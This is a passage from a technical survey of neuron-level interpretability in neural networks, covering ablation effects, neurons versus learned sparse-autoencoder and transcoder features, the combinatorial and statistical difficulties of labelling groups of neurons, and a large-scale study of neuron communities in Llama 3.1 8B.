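The opposite error is also possible, because ablating a neuron can do damage even when the neuron carries no information about the input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and nothing changed.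 The activations had a typical size of 2.53 but varied by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, and setting the neurons to zero removed it. There was no evidence that the neurons stored anything about a particular country, though most researchers would take the 27 percent drop as evidence that they held the relevant knowledge.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as a riddle that leads first to Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and then to the answer, the villain Scar. For each of 32 cases across three models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Random neurons never had this effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neuron in common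 could each change the answer, so neither set was the only place where the model handled that step. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably.

Some ablations are much more specific. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, using boards on which two cells each have only one possible digit. Fixing the neuron or neurons for one cell at their average activation lowered the probability of the right digit by 0.59 and its score by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board, general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

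*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in a small language model that have close counterparts in a second model. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the small model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports on 26 neurons in an audio model that respond to both classical music and jazz. Removing them affected music classification more than removing random neurons did, and it improved recognition of country and pop. A neuron can thus influence categories outside its label.

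### The case for single neurons

The main theoretical argument for neurons is that a network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If the layer instead applied ReLU to two mixtures, half the sum of the totals and half their difference, the mixtures would be 0 and 1. ReLU would leave them unchanged, and converting them back would give 1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0. The network's computation therefore depends on which directions are the neurons. Researchers call such a set of directions a privileged basis. After a purely linear step, any other set of directions would serve equally well.

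This makes training more likely to line features up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers that the same layers output after a further linear step. Earlier comparisons had used those output numbers to represent neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are.

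Arora and colleagues also found a neuron whose label agrees with its effect. Its automatic description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

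Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make the broadest case, based on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report that:

- removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent;
- most neurons have a single role, or one role that matters far more than the rest;
- a judge model with a neuron's description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95 percent accuracy.

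The last figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is easy to tell apart from the text that activates a neuron. A description that is too broad could therefore still do well. The first figure shows that few neurons matter at any moment, which is compatible with each of them having several meanings. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their results are also strongest for the highest activations, as in the image classifiers where weak activations produced only default labels.

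The 92.2 percent does not hold for all models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 language models had to keep for the same 2.9 percent increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as the models grew. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest one needed about twenty times as many per word or part of a word as the smallest. Whether the smaller share counts as progress depends on the purpose, because someone who wants to explain a whole prediction has more neurons to read in a large model, even if each has a clear label.

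Neurons have a practical advantage because they already exist in the model, whereas learned features and classifiers require further training, and classifiers also need labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without any training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

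### Neurons and learned features compared

If neurons are the wrong units, a researcher can train a second network to find better ones, such as the features of the sparse autoencoders described earlier. Transcoders also learn features, but they replace a layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input. On standard automated tests, such features had scored as more interpretable than neurons.

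Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on the verb task. They set every unit outside a circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the behaviour remained. They also removed the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits when units were ranked by importance with an older method. With a newer method, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and the difference between neurons and features disappeared.

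Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that each approach has strengths. They kept only the strongest neuron activations in a layer, usually about 50, and treated a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as two separate units.

| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions when the units replace the layer | **better**, after training one linear correction | worse |
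| Reproducing the layer's exact output | worse | **better** |
| Recognising concepts from a few units, eight transcoders | equal or better on every model | equal or worse |
| Strongest activation falls on the intended two-word phrase, 1,500 phrases | about 0% | **75.6%** |
| Coherence of the strongest activations | about equal | about equal |
| Coherence over the whole range of activations | worse | **better** |

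A neuron can separate text containing a concept from other text very well and still respond mainly to something else, so a label based on that separation can be misleading. In the test on two-word phrases, the best neuron for each phrase had an average AUC of 0.988, yet almost none of these neurons activated most strongly on the phrase. In a newer type of model with many more neurons, 20.1 percent did, so a shortage of neurons may be part of the reason.

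Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In the later layers of four Gemma models, these copies accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all feature activations. The remaining features were less stable. They trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starting points. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. A label for one of the other features may describe an accident of the transcoder's training and reveal little about the original model.

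The copies also mattered more to the model's behaviour than other features did in the one case tested by ablation. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. Removing the contributions of the features that copied these neurons lowered accuracy on additions from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, and removing other features had no strong effect.

But learned features sometimes isolate a concept that no single neuron does. When a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none was specific to red. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that recombining neurons can resolve it. They are less sure whether the original model itself represents the features that transcoders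 find.

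## Groups of neurons and the number of experiments they require

No single neuron in the Gemma model isolated the concept "red", so a survey that labels neurons one at a time would miss concepts like it. Concept learners can handle groups without any change, since they need only positive and negative examples. But a researcher has to decide when a group counts as active, and there are far more groups than neurons.

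### When a group counts as active

In the following invented example, a neuron counts as active if its activation is at least 5.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | boat, pier, sky, water |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | boat, pier, sky, water |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | car, road, sky |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | car, field, sky |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | mountain, sky, water |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | duck, sky, water |
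| 7 | 4 | 4 | pier, water |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | bed, lamp |

Four rules for the pair lead to four different labels, each of which classifies all eight images correctly.

| The group is active when | Positives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| all its neurons are active | 1, 2 | boat |
| any of its neurons is active | 1 to 6 | sky |
| A is active and B is not | 3, 4 | car |
| the sum A + B is at least 8 | 1, 2, 7 | pier |

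"Boat" would be a poor label for either neuron alone. With a class hierarchy, a learner would probably label A "vehicle" and B "water", which have boats in common. Image 7 is a positive example under the last rule even though neither neuron is active, because their weak activations add up. The positives also depend on the weights. With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 5, they would be images 3 and 4.

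The choice of negatives matters as much for groups as for single neurons. If both neurons must be active, images 3 to 6 are close negatives, since each activates only one of the two. A researcher whose only negatives were images 7 and 8, which activate neither neuron, could not tell "boat" from "sky".

### Counting the groups

A layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ subsets in all, including the empty one. The table shows how long a single computer would take to run the learner once for each group. The agricultural study limited each run to sixty seconds.

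| Groups | Number | At 1 second each | At 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons, pairs | 2,016 | 34 minutes | 34 hours |
| 64 neurons, triples | 41,664 | 12 hours | 29 days |
| 64 neurons, groups of four | 635,376 | 7 days | 1.2 years |
| 64 neurons, all subsets | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580 billion years | 35 trillion years |
| 4,096 neurons, pairs | 8.4 million | 97 days | 16 years |
| 4,096 neurons, triples | 11.4 billion | 360 years | 22,000 years |

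These figures assume one rule and one threshold. If a pattern can require each neuron to be active, require it to be inactive or ignore it, 64 neurons have 3⁶⁴ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. With four possible thresholds for each neuron, each pair needs 16 runs and each triple needs 64. There are infinitely many possible weighted sums, because the weights can take any value.

The number of runs also grows in proportion to the number of layers and datasets. The agricultural study needed 105,000 runs to describe 50 neurons per layer. Testing the 1,225 pairs of those 50 neurons instead would require about 2.6 million runs, which would take up to 4.9 years on one computer. A hundred computers could finish in 18 days. Testing groups of four would take the same hundred computers about nine years.

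Neurons in different layers can also work together, so a survey of a language model may have to test pairs of neurons from across the whole network. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 1,333,248 neurons in the MLP layers (the blocks of dense layers) of Gemma 3 27B. These neurons form 889 billion pairs, and testing one pair per second would take 28,000 years.

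### Four neurons for skyscrapers

The most detailed example of neuron groups labelled by a logic-based learner comes from the ADE20K experiment. ECII's labels for neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 all contained "skyscraper". Dalal and colleagues measured how many web images of skyscrapers activated several of these neurons together, and how many images from other searches did.

| Neurons | Skyscraper images, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% of maximum |
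|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | **80.6%** | **13.1%** | **0.87%** |

Using all four neurons instead of neuron 22 alone lowers the non-target rate for any activation from 54.9 to 13.1 percent, but it also lowers the target rate from 99.4 to 80.6 percent. At the stricter threshold, the non-target rate falls from 21.9 to 0.87 percent, and the group's target rate is at most 80.6 percent. If 2 percent of all images showed a skyscraper, the four-neuron group's precision would be 11 percent for any activation and at most 65 percent at the stricter threshold, compared with 4 percent and at most 8 percent for neuron 22 alone.

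Some of this improvement is automatic, because requiring another neuron to be active can never raise either rate. Adding unrelated neurons would lower the non-target rate too. The high target rate, especially for the first three neurons, is evidence that these neurons belong together. A fair test would compare them with random groups of the same size and with a stricter threshold on one neuron. Neuron 54 alone exceeds 60 percent of its maximum on 0.94 percent of the other images, about as rarely as all four neurons exceed 20 percent of theirs. We cannot tell which option detects more skyscrapers without target rates at those thresholds.

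The neurons also tend to be wrongly active for the same images. If neurons 22, 54 and 63 responded independently to other images, all three would be active for about 20 percent of them (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but the actual figure is 29.1 percent. Perhaps all three respond to other tall buildings. If so, each additional neuron of this kind would help less than the one before.

Groups for other concepts show the same pattern. Neurons 3 and 50 were both active for 97.6 percent of pillow images, slightly less than either one alone. Both exceeded 20 percent of the maximum activation for only 9.6 percent of images without pillows, compared with 28.2 and 24.2 percent for the two neurons separately.

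Dalal and colleagues point out that nobody can examine 2⁶⁴ groups, so they considered only neurons with related labels. The published table contains 14 different groups. Selecting groups this way excludes those like A and B in the invented example, because the labels "vehicle" and "water" are unrelated and give no reason to test the pair for boats. It also depends on the labels of single neurons being right, and it leaves out patterns in which a neuron has to be inactive.

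The study also did not run ECII on the images that activate all four neurons, so "skyline" or "city seen from a distance" might describe the group better than "skyscraper" does. The study does show that the group detects skyscrapers more selectively than its members do.

### Many tests and few positives

A survey of neuron groups has to allow for chance results. At the usual 5 percent significance level, one test in twenty passes even if there is no real difference. In a layer of 64 neurons, testing every pair would produce about 100 such results, and testing every group of four would produce nearly 32,000.

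This problem already affects published surveys of single neurons. In the agricultural study, about 2,400 of the 48,013 tests would have passed by chance if no neuron had any connection with the features. Since 22,332 were significant, most of the associations are probably real, though the p-values don't show which ones. Dalal and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests, but they did require a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33, which reduced the accepted results to 13,164. The error-margin analysis of the ADE20K network also used the 5 percent level for each of its 132 tests, of which six or seven would pass by chance.

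The Bonferroni correction, the strict adjustment described earlier, would require a p-value below about 0.000001 for 48,013 tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one in the list that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/m,

and accepts it and all those before it. Here i is the position in the list. With 22,332 significant results among 48,013, the limit could be no higher than 0.05 × 22,332/48,013, or 0.023, so many of the results might survive. In a survey of groups, most combinations probably mean nothing, and the limit would be much closer to Bonferroni's.

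Groups also have fewer positives than single neurons. Suppose each neuron in the ADE20K network is strongly active for 70 of the 1,370 images, about 5 percent. If the neurons were independent, a pair would share three or four of these images, and most triples would share none. With so few positives, even a perfect result can be inconclusive. Suppose three images fit a label and 61 do not, and the three that fit have the highest activations. The one-sided Mann-Whitney test then gives a p-value of 1/41,664, barely below the Bonferroni limit of 1/40,320 for 2,016 pairs.

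A minimum effect size doesn't help much with such small samples, because only large differences can be significant. If eight or fewer images fit a description and hundreds do not, any result that is significant at the 5 percent level has a Cliff's delta above 0.33. This may explain why 1,641 of the 1,642 significant results for the WeedCrop dataset also met the effect-size rule. In the Cassava dataset, which has many more images, only 2,164 of 6,046 significant results did.

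A researcher can reduce the problem by dividing the images into two parts, searching through any number of groups and labels on one part, and testing only the 100 most promising on the other. The correction then has to allow for 100 tests instead of millions. The agricultural study divided its images this way but carried every testable description forward to the second part.

### Pruning and merging

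Adding a neuron to a group never increases the number of inputs that activate all its neurons. If a survey requires at least 20 images that activate every neuron in a group, and only 12 activate both A and B, the survey can skip every larger group that contains A and B. A quarter of all subsets contain both neurons, so in a layer of 64 neurons this one pair rules out 2⁶² groups. Frequent-pattern mining uses the same principle to find products that customers often buy together, with shopping baskets in place of images and products in place of active neurons.

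How much work pruning saves depends on the threshold for strong activation. If each neuron is strongly active for 5 percent of 1,370 images and the neurons are independent, hardly any pair has 20 positives, so the search ends quickly. If each is strongly active for half the images, any six neurons are all strongly active for about 21 images, so all 75 million groups of six remain.

The same reasoning applies to patterns with inactive neurons, because each extra condition can only remove images. It also applies to the target rate for a fixed concept. Once a group's target rate is below 80 percent, no larger group that contains it can exceed 80 percent. The reasoning fails for groups that count as active when any of their neurons is active, because adding a neuron adds positives. It also fails for weighted sums, where a new neuron can add some positives and remove others.

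A survey also cannot discard a group because its label fits badly. For example, "boat" fits neurons A and B perfectly as a pair but neither one well alone. A search that kept only neurons with good individual labels might never reach the pair.

The learner also needs fewer runs when groups have identical positives. If every image that activates A and B also activates C, then the groups {A, B} and {A, B, C} have the same positives, and the learner needs to run only once for both if their negatives are also the same. Ten neurons that are always active together form 1,023 non-empty groups but have only one set of positives. For each set of inputs, frequent-pattern mining keeps the largest group, which is called a closed pattern.

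### Rules between layers

Even after pruning, there may be too many groups to read. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, note that common rule-mining methods typically return millions of rules even for small datasets. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, looks for a small set of rules that together describe a network's activations well. A rule has the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of neurons in different layers, and means that the neurons in Y are usually active when those in X are. Between a layer of 64 neurons and one of 10, there are 2⁷⁴ possible rules.

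ExplaiNN treats each neuron as on or off and chooses rules by how much they shorten a complete record of the activations. Suppose a neuron y is active for 100 of 1,000 images. Recording which 100 takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose them, or about 464 bits. Suppose also that the group X is active for 110 images, 95 of which activate y. If the activations of X are already known, it takes about 60 bits to record which 95 of the 110 activate y, and another 43 to identify the other five images that do. The rule X → y therefore saves about 361 bits, and is worth keeping if the rule itself takes fewer bits than that to write down. A rule based on a coincidence would rarely save more bits than it takes to write down, which gives some protection against false discoveries without a separate significance test for every rule.

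The rules can also tolerate noise, because ExplaiNN counts X as active if at least k of its neurons are, and it chooses k from the data. One active neuron is enough when k = 1, and all of them must be active when k equals the size of X. Values in between allow some neurons to be inactive. This helps with groups like the skyscraper neurons, where also requiring neuron 26 lowered the target rate by about 15 points.

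To avoid trying every group, ExplaiNN makes a list for each neuron y. A neuron x in the other layer goes on the list if a large enough share of the images that activate x also activate y. The algorithm sorts the list by this share and tries the first neuron, the first two, the first three and so on as the group X. A list of 64 neurons gives 64 groups to consider instead of 2⁶⁴. ExplaiNN later merges rules whose groups are similar.

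This shortcut can miss a group whose neurons are informative only together. In the invented example, suppose a neuron in the next layer is active only for the two boat images. It is active for half the images that activate A and half of those that activate B, so a minimum share of 60 percent would exclude both A and B from its list, although together they predict its activity perfectly. Fischer and colleagues say that setting the minimum to zero gives the best results but takes longer.

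According to Fischer and colleagues, the rules show which traits a network treats as shared between categories and which as specific to one. A related tool, *Prophecy* (2025), can infer rules for every label a network predicts. Such rules identify groups of neurons but do not name what the groups respond to. A concept learner could name it, using the images to which a rule applies as positive examples.

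### Starting from the concept

A researcher who already has a list of concepts can instead ask which combination of neurons represents each one. Fong's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* presents Net2Vec, a method for finding how combinations of neurons encode specific concepts. The linear classifiers trained on all 64 neurons of the ADE20K network serve a similar purpose, with one weight per neuron.

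The work then grows with the number of concepts instead of the number of groups. Broden has 1,198 concepts, so a researcher needs 1,198 sets of weights whether the layer has 64 neurons or 4,096, although each set takes longer to fit in a larger layer.

However, fitted weights are rarely exactly zero, so they may not identify a small group unless the training method penalises using many neurons. A classifier can also rely on something that accompanies the concept, as the one for "Dallas" probably did. This approach also can't discover a concept that isn't on the list. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn directions without a list, and a concept learner can describe each direction as it would a neuron, but there can be millions of directions.

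### Surveys of single neurons in language models

The largest surveys cover language models, and most describe neurons one at a time. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a review of the field, traces these surveys to Bills and colleagues (2023), who proposed describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from text that strongly activated each neuron, so the method lacks the contrast with negative examples that a concept learner relies on.

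A later database describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation described a different one of these neurons, the explanations would cover only about 15 percent of them.

Describing individual units is now cheap. *Semantic Regexes* estimates that describing all the features in one set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 would cost about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. At the prices that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando paid for GPT-4o mini, describing all 458,752 neurons in the Llama model would cost about $90 without tests and $2,800 with them. Describing its 105 billion pairs of neurons would cost about $21 million without tests and $640 million with them. Cheaper models would lower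 all these costs, but describing every pair would still cost about 229,000 times as much as describing every neuron, because there are that many pairs per neuron.

### Clustering ten million prompts

The largest survey of groups so far avoids most of these pairs by counting only those that occur. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and used a three-step method to find neurons that repeatedly mattered to the same predictions.

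1. For each prompt, estimate each neuron's influence on the most likely next token as |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the token's probability. This is roughly how much log p would change if the activation were zero. Keep the five most influential neurons in each of 30 layers.
2. Count how many prompts each pair of neurons shares. Link the pair if it shares at least five prompts and the count is at least eight standard deviations above what their separate frequencies predict.
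3. Divide the linked neurons into clusters, called communities, with an algorithm that looks for sets with many strong links among themselves. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

Each prompt contributes 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs, out of 92 billion possible pairs in those layers. In the second step, the minimum of five shared prompts excludes coincidences between neurons that are rarely influential. Two neurons that are each influential on 100 prompts would share an average of 0.001 prompts by chance, so sharing just one would put them more than 30 standard deviations above that average. For more common neurons, the limit of eight standard deviations is high because there are so many pairs. If counts were normally distributed, a limit of five standard deviations would let through about 26,000 of 92 billion unrelated pairs, while a limit of eight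 would let through almost none. Real counts are not exactly normal, so these figures are only a guide.

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on ten million new prompts by setting neurons to zero. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. A community passed on a prompt if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7 and keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers caused at most 0.2. A few neurons that influence almost everything always stayed on. Removing all the neurons in those layers except these few also had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise the layers would not matter to the prediction.

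For 10.3 percent of the new prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. Communities of up to 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 percent. Randomly shuffled communities passed for 3 percent. Some successes are expected by chance, because the survey tried many communities on each prompt and many selections of layers for each community. In 3.3 percent of prompts, a single community passed in at least 12 layers at once. These figures cover only what the tested layers contribute to each prediction.

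One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7 percent ended in the article "an". On 8,000 other prompts with this ending, removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four of the always-influential neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, caused a divergence of only 0.053.

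GPT-5.6-Terra described and classified the communities from prompts on which they had passed and from the studied model's predictions before and after each community was removed. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 42.3 percent of communities. Grammar accounted for 2.9 percent of communities but 15.3 percent of the prompts that the classified communities explained. GPT-5.6-Terra did not receive similar prompts on which the community had no effect, so it had no close negatives to rule out overly broad labels. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

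The method can also miss groups. It analyses only the last token of each prompt, needs many examples of a behaviour, and assigns each neuron to just one community at each level of detail, although a neuron may take part in several.

Finding a community does not show how its members work together. For the "an" community, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of its six neurons on 100 prompts, with the rest of the six layers switched off. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons kept, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 0.06 with all six. Removing any one of them barely changed the divergence, another case of the redundancy described earlier. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing every subset is possible only for small groups. The community for multiplication has 42 neurons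 and would require 4.4 trillion experiments.
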